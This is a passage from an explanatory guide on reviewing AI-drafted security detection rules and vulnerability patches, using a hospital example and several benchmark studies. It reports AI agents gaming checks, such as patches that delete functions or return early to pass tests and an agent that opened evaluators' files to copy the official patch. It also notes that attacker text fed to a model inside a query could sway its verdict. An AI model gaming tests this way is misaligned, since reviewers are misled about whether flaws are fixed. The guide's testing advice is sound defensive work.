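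Some companies have automated this step. Help Net Security's *Mars Security brings threat intelligence to detection in real time* (2026) describes a product that writes rules from newly published reports on attackers. Before offering a rule, the product replays it on the customer's last 30 days of telemetry and reports the number of matches and the number of false alarms among them. Someone on the customer's team then either dismisses the rule or accepts it, which puts it live. A low count on past data doesn't mean that the rule would catch the attack, so the customer still has to stage the attack before accepting the rule.

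GreyNoise, a company that records attack traffic with sensors across the internet, is building a similar process that gives its engineers a larger role. AI agents collect what is known about a vulnerability, search stored traffic for signs of exploitation and draft the detection logic. The engineers review the draft along with a summary of what the agents did, and can test any changes against the stored traffic. Once a rule is live, agents keep looking for new information and propose updates, which the engineers also review.

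The hospital's team asks the model for an exclusion to stop the rule from alerting on the maintenance job. It then replays the rule on the 30 days before the ones it has just used and gets no false alerts. This result limits how high the false-alert rate can be, but does not prove that it is zero. If each event has a chance p of causing a false alert, the chance of getting none in n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty days contain 1.2 billion events, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1.2 billion, or one false alert every ten days on average.

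This bound holds only if future activity resembles past activity. A later version of the converter might start a shell each time it launches, or the hospital might run an archive job once a year. The reviewer should therefore ask the people who run the service about rare jobs and planned updates.

The events are not independent either. One scheduled job can produce thousands of matches in a night, so it may be safer to count days instead of events. Thirty days without a false alert suggest that fewer than about 10% of days will have one, but a day that does could bring any number of them.

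It also matters that the team replayed the rule on an earlier month than the one it used to write the exclusion. On the same month, the rule would almost certainly have produced no false alerts, and the bound would have been worthless.

### Overlap and running cost

A new rule may catch only attacks that older rules already catch. Suppose the hospital already has a rule that alerts when a service account lists the users on a machine, as intruders often do after they get in. This older rule catches six of the nine mock attacks that the shell rule catches. The shell rule catches the three it misses and gives an earlier warning of the other six. The shell rule is worth keeping, but the monitoring system should group the two alerts so that analysts do not investigate the same intrusion twice.

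Overlapping rules can also hide each other's value. If two rules catch the same 100 attacks, neither has a unique find, and a team that deletes both for that reason will miss all 100. The safe way to prune is to remove one rule at a time and recount the unique finds. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) mentions RuleGenie, a research system that looks for redundancy in sets of rules. A person should still decide which of two overlapping rules to keep, since the one with fewer unique finds may use less computing power or be easier to understand.

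The load a rule puts on the monitoring system depends mostly on how much data each search reads. If the hospital's system runs the shell rule every five minutes, it performs 288 searches a day. If each search covers only the newest five minutes, together they read the day's 40 million events once. If a model has written the query so that each search covers the previous 24 hours, they read 11.5 billion events a day and find nothing extra. The reviewer should let consecutive searches overlap slightly to catch events that arrive late. The reviewer should also time the query on a full day's data, because a search that takes six minutes and starts every five will fall steadily behind.

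### Exclusions

An exclusion tells the monitoring system what to ignore, so each one is a possible hiding place for an attacker. Elastic Security Labs' *Beyond Behaviors* explains that behaviour-based rules are usually good at catching attacks that simpler rules miss, but that the same behaviour can be legitimate. Analysts respond by adding exclusions, which tend to accumulate because every new business tool or testing program needs another one.

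The hospital's model drafted this exclusion for the maintenance job:

```yaml
    maintenance:
        CommandLine|contains: 'cleanup'
    condition: selection and not maintenance
```

The rule now ignores any shell with the word "cleanup" in its command, so an attacker could avoid it by giving a script that name. The reviewer replaces the exclusion with a narrower one:

```yaml
    maintenance:
        User: 'maint'
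        CommandLine: '/bin/bash /opt/referrals/nightly_cleanup.sh'
    condition: selection and not maintenance
```

The rule ignores an event only if both lines match. An attacker who gets in through an uploaded letter has the converter's account, not `maint`, so copying the command would not make the rule ignore the event. The administrators also confirm that the converter's account can neither switch to `maint` nor edit the script. If it could edit the script, the attacker could put commands into the one file that the rule ignores.

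The two versions give the same result in the replay, with no false alerts in 30 days. The difference will show only if someone reads the exclusion or runs a test in which the attacker imitates the maintenance job. The team should also run each exclusion as a separate search to see everything it hides, and record who asked for it and when someone will review it. The best solution may be for the developers to change the maintenance job so that it no longer starts a shell from the converter. The hospital could then delete the exclusion.

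Elastic proposes replacing long lists of exceptions with a language model inside the query. The query groups related events, sends a summary to the model and raises an alert only if the model's verdict and confidence justify one. This may suppress many false alarms, but reviewers cannot read the model's exclusions in advance as they could a list of exceptions. An attacker may also control some of the text in the summary, such as a file name, and could use it to influence the verdict. Analysts would get no alert for events the model dismisses, so a team using such a query should test it with staged attacks and regularly read a sample of what it suppressed.

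Any change to an exclusion can break the rule, so the team repeats the staged attacks and the replay afterwards. The shell rule is then ready to go live as an alert.

### Sublime Security's comparison with human rules

Bertiger and colleagues compared AI-written detection rules with human ones. They work for Sublime Security, an e-mail security company, and tested its own product, ADÉ, an AI system that writes rules for a human reviewer to approve. They took rules that Sublime's experts had written and hid them from ADÉ one at a time. For each hidden rule, an expert chose one malicious e-mail that the rule would have caught, and ADÉ had to write a new rule from that e-mail alone. The researchers then ran both rules on about 45,000 e-mails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days and compared the results with human experts' labels.

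They gave each rule a score between 0 and 1:

Score = ½ × (malicious e-mails flagged ÷ all e-mails flagged + unique malicious e-mails flagged ÷ all e-mails flagged)

The first fraction is precision. The second counts only malicious e-mails that no other Sublime rule had found, so it measures what the rule adds. A precise rule that finds no such e-mails scores 0.5.

The formula leaves out the malicious e-mails that a rule misses. A rule that flags one malicious e-mail, which no other rule has found, and then never fires again gets a perfect 1.0. The researchers explain that they do not know how many e-mails each rule ought to catch, which is a common problem in security. They do know how many the human rule caught, though, and that comparison changes the picture:

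| Attack | Rule | Malicious e-mails flagged | Harmless e-mails flagged | Unique malicious e-mails | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDF asking the victim to phone a scammer | AI | 31 | 0 | 23 | 0.871 |
| | Human | 756 | 9 | 747 | 0.982 |
| Fake voicemail notification | AI | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.917 |
| | Human | 304 | 40 | 264 | 0.826 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | AI | 116 | 16 | 75 | 0.723 |
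| | Human | 33 | 2 | 31 | 0.914 |
| All 11 attacks (average score) | AI | 740 | 16 | 588 | 0.828 |
| | Human | 3,345 | 66 | 2,428 | 0.863 |

For the phone scam, the AI rule made no errors and scored only 0.111 below the human rule, but the human rule found 24 times as many malicious e-mails. For the fake voicemails, the AI rule scored higher, although it found six malicious e-mails and the human rule found 304. Most security teams would probably choose the human rule and accept 40 false alarms to catch 298 more malicious e-mails.

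In the Coinbase case, by contrast, the AI rule was broader than the human rule. It flagged 16 harmless e-mails, compared with the human rule's two, but it also found more than three times as many malicious ones, including 75 that no other rule had caught. The human rule still scored higher because a larger share of its finds was unique. This result shows that AI rules are not always too narrow or always accurate.

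Across all 11 attacks, precision was 98% for both the AI and human rules, and their average scores were close. But the AI rules flagged only 22% as many malicious e-mails as the human rules. These totals combine the results of separate rules, so they may count some e-mails twice. The AI rule scored higher than the human rule for five attacks, but it found fewer malicious e-mails in all five.

Bertiger and colleagues point out that the comparison was harder on the AI because ADÉ worked from a single message, whereas the human experts had designed their rules around a broad pattern of behaviour and much more data. The researchers also chose human rules that were likely to have matched something in the test e-mails, which favours the human side. ADÉ might find more if given ten varied examples of each attack, but the experiment did not test that. A team could also ask it for a separate rule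 for each example, at an average of about $2.50 per rule, but would then have many narrow rules to run and maintain.

Other features of the study make it hard to generalise. Sublime sells ADÉ, and its employees wrote the human rules, labelled the e-mails, selected the examples and designed the score. They published a result in which their product found far fewer attacks than their colleagues did, which is some reason to trust the counts. However, they list 18 hidden rules and give results for only 11. The e-mails had come to Sublime for analysis, so the proportion of malicious ones was probably much higher than in an ordinary inbox, and precision in normal use would be lower. Sublime's rules send a message to a model or an analyst for further examination and do not usually trigger action by themselves, so the results do not support letting such a rule block mail.

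The hospital's security team should give the model several example attacks where it can, because a rule drafted from one recorded attack is likely to describe that attack too closely. If an older human-written rule exists, the team should compare the number of attacks each rule finds as well as each rule's precision.

### Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark

In March 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft published CTI-REALM, a test of whether AI agents can turn written reports about attackers into working detection rules. They selected 37 public reports and references, carried out the attacks on real machines in an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud, and recorded the telemetry. The main version has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on Kubernetes (a system for running software in containers) and 8 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In an easy Linux task, the agent must detect someone scheduling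 a command to run later. The Azure tasks are all hard and involve several steps by an intruder, such as creating a restricted administrative group and then adding accounts to it.

The agent can search the reports, inspect the format of 12 log sources and run queries on the telemetry. It must submit a Sigma rule and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's query language. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, which combines five parts:

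| Part | Greatest possible reward |
|---|---:|
| Finding the relevant report | 0.125 |
| Naming the attacker's techniques | 0.075 |
| Finding the right log sources | 0.100 |
| Running at least two successful queries | 0.050 |
| Quality of the final rule and query | 0.650 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average reward of the 16 model configurations in the study, at 0.637. The average across all 16 was 0.585 on Linux tasks, 0.517 on Kubernetes tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks.

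These numbers are average scores that include partial credit, not success rates, although a post on Microsoft's own Tech Community site refers to a "28% success rate" for cloud detections. An agent that did everything else right could earn 0.35 without writing a useful rule, so the cloud average of 0.282 could come from tasks in which no rule worked, or from a few good rules among many failures. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the final rule and query, or 57%, but that doesn't mean 57% of its rules were fit for use.

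The score for the final part combines two measurements. The KQL query runs on the recorded telemetry and gets an F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. A language model grades the Sigma rule by reading it, with a quarter of the grade for syntax and the rest for how specifically the rule describes the attack. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the page for the published test code, reports a strong correlation of 0.87 between these grades and human grades on 20 samples. But two readers can agree that a rule looks good without running it, so a hospital that wanted to deploy the Sigma version would still have to translate it and stage the attack to test it.

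The F1 score can also miss the false positives that make behaviour rules difficult. The benchmark counts a result as correct if its fields match a set of patterns, for example the name of a clipboard program and the shell that started it. If an ordinary user ran that program from that shell, the benchmark would count the match as a detected attack.

The benchmark cannot test long-run noise because each log source covers only one to three days. A query with no false alerts in three days could still raise about one a day, by the same reasoning as for the hospital's 30 days. Jobs that run weekly or monthly may not appear. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the data volumes of a real security team, so it doesn't measure running cost in production either.

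A model's performance can vary widely between tasks. In repeated runs on half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's rewards ranged from 0 to 0.94, so a team that chooses a model by its average will still receive some worthless drafts. The hospital's shell rule resembles the easier Linux tasks because it covers one kind of event on one machine. A rule that connected the uploaded letter, the shell and a later database login would be closer to the cloud tasks, so its reviewer should expect more errors and stage the whole sequence.

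Two further experiments in the study tested help that people can give. Removing the attack reports and related tools lowered the average rewards of five models by 0.077 to 0.150. The researchers attribute this to worse rules, but much of the drop was automatic, because an agent without the reports cannot earn the 0.125 for finding the right one. The quality of the final rules, scored from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. The benefit was clearer for written expert advice on workflow, query patterns and common mistakes, which raised the reward of a small model, GPT-5-Mini, from 0.371 to 0.432 and closed a third of the gap to GPT-5. The hospital could write similar notes about its own log format and known maintenance jobs.

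The study also summarises earlier research on generated rules. SigmaGen trains language models to write Sigma rules. LLMCloudHunter writes them from attack reports and reached 92% precision in extracting the names of the cloud commands an attacker used. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, because a rule can contain every correct command and still flag administrators who use the same ones.

### Newer models and a newer benchmark

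Microsoft later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the results in its *CTI-REALM* post. It reports that Claude models now hold the top three places, with rewards from 0.624 to 0.685. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 scored 0.637 and 0.624 in March, so the 0.685 must belong to Mythos Preview. This lead is modest, given that the benchmark has only 50 tasks and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 0.562 to 0.712. The platform averages in the post are still those from March, so they do not show whether Mythos Preview does better on cloud attacks. Microsoft still calls for human review before anyone deploys a generated rule.

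Sakana AI reported a higher score for its Fugu-Cyber system, which coordinates several specialised agents behind a single interface. Agentpedia, an online guide, quotes the company's announcement of 21 July 2026, which gives 72.1 on CTI-REALM, or 0.721 on the scale from 0 to 1. The result is self-reported, and it is hard to compare with the March results because Chakraborty and colleagues gave every model the same simple single-agent setup to compare the models alone.

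On 12 November 2026 GreyNoise launched the AI Cyber Index, which tests 46 models on 145 problems in three areas: detecting attacks in network traffic, detecting malicious files and investigating attacks. The index scores each detection rule by running it on recorded data and comparing the matches with GreyNoise's labels. It also reports how often each model refuses a task, how long it takes and what it costs. GreyNoise collects its data from internet-exposed systems that it uses to attract attackers. A hospital can use the index to choose a model, but it still has to replay each rule on its own telemetry, because GreyNoise's data doesn't include the hospital's maintenance jobs.

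## Testing a patch by running it

The hospital's developers can install the two-line converter patch in their isolated copy and watch what it does. They run four tests, in the order that Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used to evaluate AI-written patches. A wrong patch can pass any of them:

| Test | Question | A wrong patch that would pass |
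|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched software compile? | One that compiles but leaves the flaw in place |
| Proof of concept | Does the malformed letter still crash the converter? | One that rejects every letter |
| Regression tests | Do existing functions still work, as far as the old tests cover them? | One that rejects only kinds of letter missing from the old tests |
| Developer's test | Does the converter treat similar letters as its developers intend? | One that fails in a case the developers did not think of |

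The build test takes little effort and catches errors that reading the patch can miss. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had two language models judge patches without running them. The models' verdicts matched real test results for only 76% to 81% of patches. In one case, a model approved a patch for Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data, although the patch did not compile.

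For the second test, the developers first run the proof of concept on the unpatched converter. If it doesn't crash that version, a run without a crash on the patched version is not evidence that the patch works. The developers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Le and colleagues count only crashes caused by the vulnerability, because a program should often stop with an error when it receives a bad file. At the hospital, a run that ends with the message `ERR_BAD_FILE` therefore counts as a pass.

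### Variant inputs, fuzzing and repeated runs

A proof of concept is a single input, and a patch may block that input while leaving others that work just as well. Suppose the converter reserves 64 bytes for a patient's name and the malformed letter claims to contain a name of 5,000 bytes. The developers vary the stated length and the number of bytes that the file really contains:

| Stated length | Bytes in the file | What the patched converter does |
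|---:|---:|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Rejects the letter |
| 64 | 64 | Fills the whole space, with no room for the zero byte that marks the end of a text in the C language |
| 60 | 10 | Copies the 10 bytes, then 50 more from whatever comes next in memory |
| 20 | 20 | Converts the letter normally |

The most worrying letter is the one that gives the name's length as 60 bytes but contains only 10. The patch checks that the name fits into its destination but not that the file contains all of it, so the converter could read into neighbouring memory. That memory could hold part of another patient's letter, which would then appear in the converted document. The converter may not crash in either of the two faulty cases, so the developers run the variants on a build with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.

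Fuzzing automates the search for such inputs. A fuzzer typically starts with a few ordinary letters, changes them at random and runs the converter on each result. It keeps the altered letters that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. At 1,000 letters a second, it tries 3.6 million an hour. It would probably find the 10-byte case soon, since it only has to cut a letter short. But an ordinary fuzzer detects crashes and memory errors, and would miss a converter that rejects a genuine letter without crashing, so it cannot replace regression tests.

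The developers should keep every input that has crashed the converter and test each new patch against all of them. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while repairing flaws as fuzzers find them. The method rests on the assumption that a correct patch will also stop other crashes with the same cause. A patch that stops only some of those crashes may have treated a symptom rather than the cause.

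Some flaws appear only sometimes, for example when two operations happen to run in a particular order. Le and colleagues therefore run each proof of concept ten times and fail the patch if any run crashes. If an unrepaired flaw causes a crash in 30% of runs, the chance that all ten runs miss it is 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). That chance rises to 35% for a flaw that causes a crash in 10% of runs, and to 90% for one that does so in 1%.

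The developers should measure the crash rate before they apply the patch and use it to choose the number of runs. If the flaw causes a crash with probability p in each run, they need about 3/p runs without a crash to be 95% confident that the patch has changed something, by the same reasoning as for false alerts. That means 30 runs at a 10% crash rate and 300 at 1%. Even then, the patch may only have altered the timing and made the crash rarer.

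### Two patches for PHP's range() function

PHP, a programming language used mostly for websites, has a function, `range()`, that lists the values between two end points. If one end point is a number and the other is a number written as text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, PHP should treat the text as a number.

Some mixed calls crashed PHP. The function represented each type of value by an internal number, and added the numbers for its two arguments to decide whether both were text. Some mixed pairs reached the same total as two texts, so the function handled a number as text and crashed. Le and colleagues compare two repairs:

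- PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check for mixed arguments and sent those to the code that handles numbers.
- A more defensive patch checks both types just before the point of the crash and reports an error if either argument is not text.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The first two rows of the table below are ordinary calls, and the third is the case in the developers' new test. Counting down from 9.9 in steps of 1 gives the ten numbers.

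| Harmless call | Expected output | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(1, 3)` | 1, 2, 3 | Correct | Correct |
| `range('a', 'c')` | a, b, c | Correct | Correct |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 9.9, 8.9, 7.9, 6.9, 5.9, 4.9, 3.9, 2.9, 1.9, 0.9 | Correct | Error |

Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])` as the proof of concept, but the title of the original bug report has `range(9.9, '0')`. If the title is right, the proof-of-concept test and the developer's test make the same call and differ only in what they check. The proof-of-concept test checks only whether PHP crashes, so it passes even if PHP returns an error message, while the developer's test checks whether PHP returns the ten numbers.

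The hospital's draft rejects some inputs, as the defensive patch does, and the first three tests cannot show whether any of the rejected inputs are letters the hospital needs.

Kim and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the crash and passes the available functional tests. They noticed that some of their AI agents quickly produced plausible patches by deleting a function or returning from it early. Such patches often pass when a project has few tests of what the software is supposed to do, so passing a small set of regression tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

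### Results for 112 bugs

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They included a bug only if the developers had added a meaningful test for it and the developers' own patch passed all four tests. They excluded projects that took more than half an hour to build and test.

Three Claude models tried to repair every bug through OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Each model received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the proof of concept.

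| Model | Stopped the proof of concept | Passed regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the proof of concept but failed the developer's test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 109 (97.3%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 106 (94.6%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 106 (94.6%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

Opus 4.7 was the strongest of the three models, but of its 101 patches that stopped the proof of concept, 33 failed the developer's test. The regression tests caught few of these, since nearly all patches passed them. A team that stopped after three tests would have thought the models were close to solving the problem.

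Failing a developer's test does not prove that the software is still vulnerable. The patch may have left part of the flaw in place, or removed the flaw but broken something else, as the defensive PHP patch did. It may also be a good repair that differs from the developers' in some detail, since some developers' tests are too narrow, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. The share of bad patches could therefore be lower than a third, but it could also be higher, because a patch that passes can still be wrong.

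The bugs probably come from better-maintained projects than average, and Le and colleagues warn that small differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but the gap between the two tests narrowed only from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points over the three models. A team should therefore measure the gap again for a new model rather than assume it has closed.

Human reviewers found a similar gap in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kim and colleagues' system submitted 42 patches without human help, and the organisers checked each by hand and confirmed 31 (74%) as correct. On a related set of 92 planted vulnerabilities, 84 of the system's patches (91%) were plausible, but these were checked only by automatic tests.

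These patches are dangerous because they look finished, and they misled most of the students who received one in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment.

### What the models could see during the tests

Le and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.0 without the instructions for building and testing each project. The percentages of bugs that passed each test were:

| | C/C++ | Go | Rust | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
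| Proof of concept, without instructions | 72.0% | 72.6% | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| Proof of concept, with instructions | 92.0% | 69.4% | 84.0% | 77.7% |
| Developer's test, without instructions | 28.0% | 40.3% | 56.0% | 41.1% |
| Developer's test, with instructions | 36.0% | 41.9% | 56.0% | 43.8% |

The instructions helped most in C and C++, where each project builds differently. Go and Rust projects usually build with one standard command, which a model can guess. The 20-point gain in C and C++ amounts to five bugs, but only two of them show up in the developer's test. The hospital's converter is written in C, so its developers should give the model the build commands, but they should expect more patches to stop the crash than to do what the developers want.

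When Sonnet 4.0 could see the proofs of concept for the 62 Go bugs, which were short readable programs, 16 more patches stopped the proof of concept, but only four more passed the developer's test. For the C and C++ bugs, where most proofs of concept were files that a model could not easily interpret, neither number changed. A model that has seen a test can tailor its patch to that test, so the hospital should hold back some of its variant letters until the patch is ready.

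Internet access and project history can give away the whole answer. Le and colleagues describe one case of each, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.5:

- With web search switched on, the agent looked up a flaw in a Go package named xz and downloaded the developers' fix. Its own patch followed the same approach and passed.
- With the full project history in its folder, the agent looked up an earlier fix for a related bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. It copied that fix almost line for line and passed.

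In a third case, an agent with overly broad permissions opened the evaluators' files, found the official patch and reproduced it. These three cases show that a score can be too high, but they do not measure how much internet access or visible history would raise an average score. Le and colleagues blocked both in their main experiments.

Faults in the test setup can also lower a score. One agent correctly repaired Fiber, a Go web framework, and improved an existing test. The developers' test changed the same file, so the evaluation software could not add the developers' test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of bugs in a full run. In other runs, Claude Code sent each command to a second model for a safety check. The researchers' system could not reach that model, so each command waited about two minutes, and large projects ran out of time.

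A model may also remember a fix from its training data. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 15 published Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial versions, which reintroduced the flaws by altering the official fixes. The models repaired the published ones more often, possibly because they remembered the fixes. But the artificial versions already contain something that looks like a repair, which may have misled the models, and 28 of the 41 came from four of the 15 vulnerabilities. The models are also now old.

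Le and colleagues doubt that memorization explains their results, because a model that recalled the official fixes should have passed many more of the developers' tests. They also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for vulnerability repair. None of the five used with AI agents addressed every problem they identified, and several run their tests on code in which the agent could have changed or deleted the tests.

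If the flaw is in an open-source library, a hospital's developers should look for the maintainer's patch before asking a model for one. Copying the official fix would spoil a benchmark result, but it is often the best thing to do in a hospital. The developers still have to prevent the model from reading or editing the tests that decide whether its patch passes. They can store those tests where the model has no access and restore all other test files to their original versions before each run.

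### PatchEval and VulnRepairEval

Two benchmarks from 2025 reported much lower success rates than Le and colleagues did. Wei and colleagues' PatchEval covers 1,000 vulnerabilities, 230 of which have an isolated environment for running tests. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 400 vulnerabilities and ended with 23 that had a working exploit.

| | PatchEval | VulnRepairEval |
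|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities tested | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | 23 in Python |
| Systems | Ten models alone and three agents | 12 models alone, eight of them also with an agent |
| Help in the main test | The vulnerable function and a description of the flaw | The whole vulnerable file, but no description |
| Security test | Proof of concept | Original exploit |
| Test of existing functions | Unit tests, which check small parts of a program | None |
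| Best result from a model alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52 (22.6%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 (21.7%) |
| Best result with an agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro with SWE-agent, 53 (23.0%) | DeepSeek V3 with SWE-agent, 6 (26.1%) |

Only PatchEval shows how many patches survived a stricter test:

| System | Stopped the proof of concept | Also passed unit tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 52 |
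| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | 42 | 40 |
| All 13 systems | 638 | 557 |

Unit tests eliminated 81 of the 638 patches, or 13%. This is much lower than the third that failed in Le and colleagues' study, but the tests are hard to compare. Wei and colleagues searched for tests that developers had committed with or near a fix, and accepted one as a proof of concept if it failed before the fix and passed afterwards. Many of their proofs of concept therefore resemble what Le and colleagues call developer's tests, and most of the wrong patches probably failed at the proof-of-concept stage.

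DeepSeek-V3 lost 12 of its 53 patches to the unit tests, the largest share, and fell from second place to joint fourth among the models working alone. In VulnRepairEval, which has no such tests, DeepSeek V3 with an agent had the highest score of all. Wang and colleagues explain that it tended to filter dangerous inputs, which blocked the exploits but did not always address the cause. It led by only one vulnerability, which may be chance, but a benchmark without functional tests does reward this kind of patch. A patch that broke the program completely could also make an exploit fail.

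Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed exploit is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a repair, and they recommend further checks, including fuzzing, before anyone accepts a model's patch. But their models mostly failed earlier, because they did not find the flaw in the file. DeepSeek V3 reported no vulnerability in 87% of cases when used without an agent, and in 26% with one.

In PatchEval, models repaired more when they were told which tests had failed and could try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52 repairs to 122 after five rounds and 134 after ten. This is a good way to draft a patch, but the final score is no longer independent, because the model has adjusted its patch to the same tests that produce the score. The hospital's team avoided this mistake with its detection rule by replaying the rule on a different month. A team can do the same for a patch by running a separate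 set of tests and never giving the model the results.

Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones, so the success rates of 20% to 26% are poor estimates of what a current model can do. Wei and colleagues have published their environments and tests, so a team can test the model it uses, though a newer model may have seen the benchmark in training.

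### Writing the missing developer's test

The hospital has only just found the flaw in its own converter, so nobody has written a developer's test for it. The best person to write one is a developer who knows the converter but did not work on the patch. Someone from the referrals office should help, because the developer may not know which unusual letters the hospital has to accept. If the software belongs to another organisation, the software's maintainer should write the test or at least confirm the expected results.

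The expected results should come from a specification, not the patch. In the PHP example, the obvious source was the language's manual. The hospital can use the published format for referral letters, the converter's documentation and the needs of the people who read the converted letters. The developer should write down the expected results before seeing the patch, for the same reason that reviewers should not start from a model's list of defects.

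Past letters help fill gaps in the specification. Suppose the developers run 50,000 stored letters through the old and patched converters, on isolated machines approved for patient data. The results are identical for 49,988 letters, but the patched converter rejects the other 12, all with names of 65 to 80 bytes. The old converter had written a few bytes too far each time without visible harm. The letter format allows names of up to 128 bytes, so the patch is wrong to reject these letters. The old output is only a guide, since the old converter contained the flaw.

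The developer and the referrals office agree on these tests:

| Letter | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Name of 20 bytes | Converts with the name unchanged |
| Name of 128 bytes | Converts with the complete name |
| Name of 129 bytes | Rejects the letter and tells the referrals office |
| Stated length 60, but only 10 bytes in the file | Rejects the letter and tells the referrals office |

The draft patch fails the tests with the 128-byte name and the missing bytes. The developers describe the requirements to the model, without showing it the tests, and receive a new version:

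```diff
-char name[64];
+char name[129];
 size_t n = read_length(file);
+if (n > 128 || n > bytes_left(file))
+    return ERR_BAD_FILE;
 memcpy(name, file->data, n);
+name[n] = '\0';
```

The converter now has room for the longest valid name and its end marker, and it copies only bytes that the file contains. This version passes all four tests on the list, but someone still has to read it for faults that the tests don't cover.

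The model that wrote the patch can help with the tests by suggesting strange letters and writing the test code. It should not be the tests' only author, because it may repeat the patch's mistake in them. For example, if a model wrote the defensive PHP patch on the mistaken premise that `range()` must reject mixed arguments, it would then write a test that checks for an error, and the patch would pass.

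Suppose the model misreads the letter format in 20% of its patches. If it repeats the misreading in 80% of the tests for those patches, 16% of all its patches will be wrong and still pass. If a developer writes the tests instead, and independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, the figure falls to 2%. A second model may check the patches better than the first, but both could have learned the same wrong idea from similar training data.

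People make mistakes too, so a second person should check the expected results. When Wei and colleagues built PatchEval, four security researchers isolated the essential lines of 1,000 official fixes, and a second team of experts then revised 103 of them.

The developers also have to make sure that the tests can fail. Tests for the flaw should fail on the old converter and pass on the repaired one, which is the rule Wei and colleagues used. Tests with ordinary letters should pass on both, so the developers check that these can fail by running them on a deliberately bad patch that rejects everything. A test that still passes on that patch is not checking the result.

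The fuzzer can keep running after the release. The developers add any new crash to their collection and keep the new tests with the converter's regression tests so that a later change cannot bring the flaw back unnoticed.

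## Reading a patch for root cause, changed behaviour and new flaws

The second version of the hospital's converter patch passes all the developers' tests but still has four problems. To find any of them, a developer has to read the surrounding code as well as the changed lines.

### What the hospital's reader finds

The reader starts with the dangerous operation, here the line that copies the patient's name into memory. A patch can remove that operation, put a check directly in front of it, or block one of the routes that lead to it. Blocking a route is the weakest repair because an attacker can look for another. The hospital's patch checks the length immediately before the copy, so letters from all four routes have to pass the check. The same check in the upload page would also have stopped the proof of concept, but it would have left the other three routes open.

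The reader then looks for sibling code, which is other code with the same mistake. They search for every place where the converter uses a length stated in the file, and find that the code for an older letter format copies the referring doctor's address without any check. The fuzzer missed this because none of its starting letters used the old format.

The longer names cause the second problem. A separate printing program puts "URGENT: " in front of the patient's name on some letters and stores the result in a 100-byte space. Every name in the stored letters fit, but a 128-byte name needs 137 bytes with the prefix and the end marker, so the printing program can now overflow that space. The first draft of the patch, which refused names over 64 bytes, would have prevented this by accident.

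The third problem is that, with the patch in place, one damaged letter would hold up all the valid letters behind it. The nightly job converts letters one after another and stops at the first error. This didn't matter before because the old converter never returned `ERR_BAD_FILE`. The reader can see this problem only in the code that calls the converter.

The patch also creates a new flaw. The converter opens the letter's file a few lines above the change and closes it a few lines below, but the new `return` exits before the file is closed. Linux normally lets a program keep 1,024 files open, so after about a thousand rejected letters the converter can't open any more. An attacker could stop the service by uploading a thousand bad letters. The tests restart the converter for each letter, and the fuzzer supplies letters from memory without opening files, so neither revealed the flaw. A coverage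 report, which lists the lines that the tests ran, wouldn't have revealed it either, because the tests did run the new `return`.

Finally, the reader checks whether the stated cause is the real one. Suppose the model's explanation is that the space for the name was too small, when the real cause is that the converter uses a length supplied by the sender without checking it. Only enlarging the space to 8,000 bytes would stop the 5,000-byte proof of concept from crashing the converter, which would seem to confirm the explanation. But a 9,000-byte name would still cause a crash, and if a letter stated 60 bytes and contained 10, the converter would still copy whatever comes next in memory. To decide between two explanations, the reader can test a case where they predict different results.

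The developers therefore ask for one function that does all such copying:

```text
copy_text(source, length, destination):
    if length > bytes available in source
       or length + 1 > space in destination:
        report a bad letter
    copy the text and add the end marker
```

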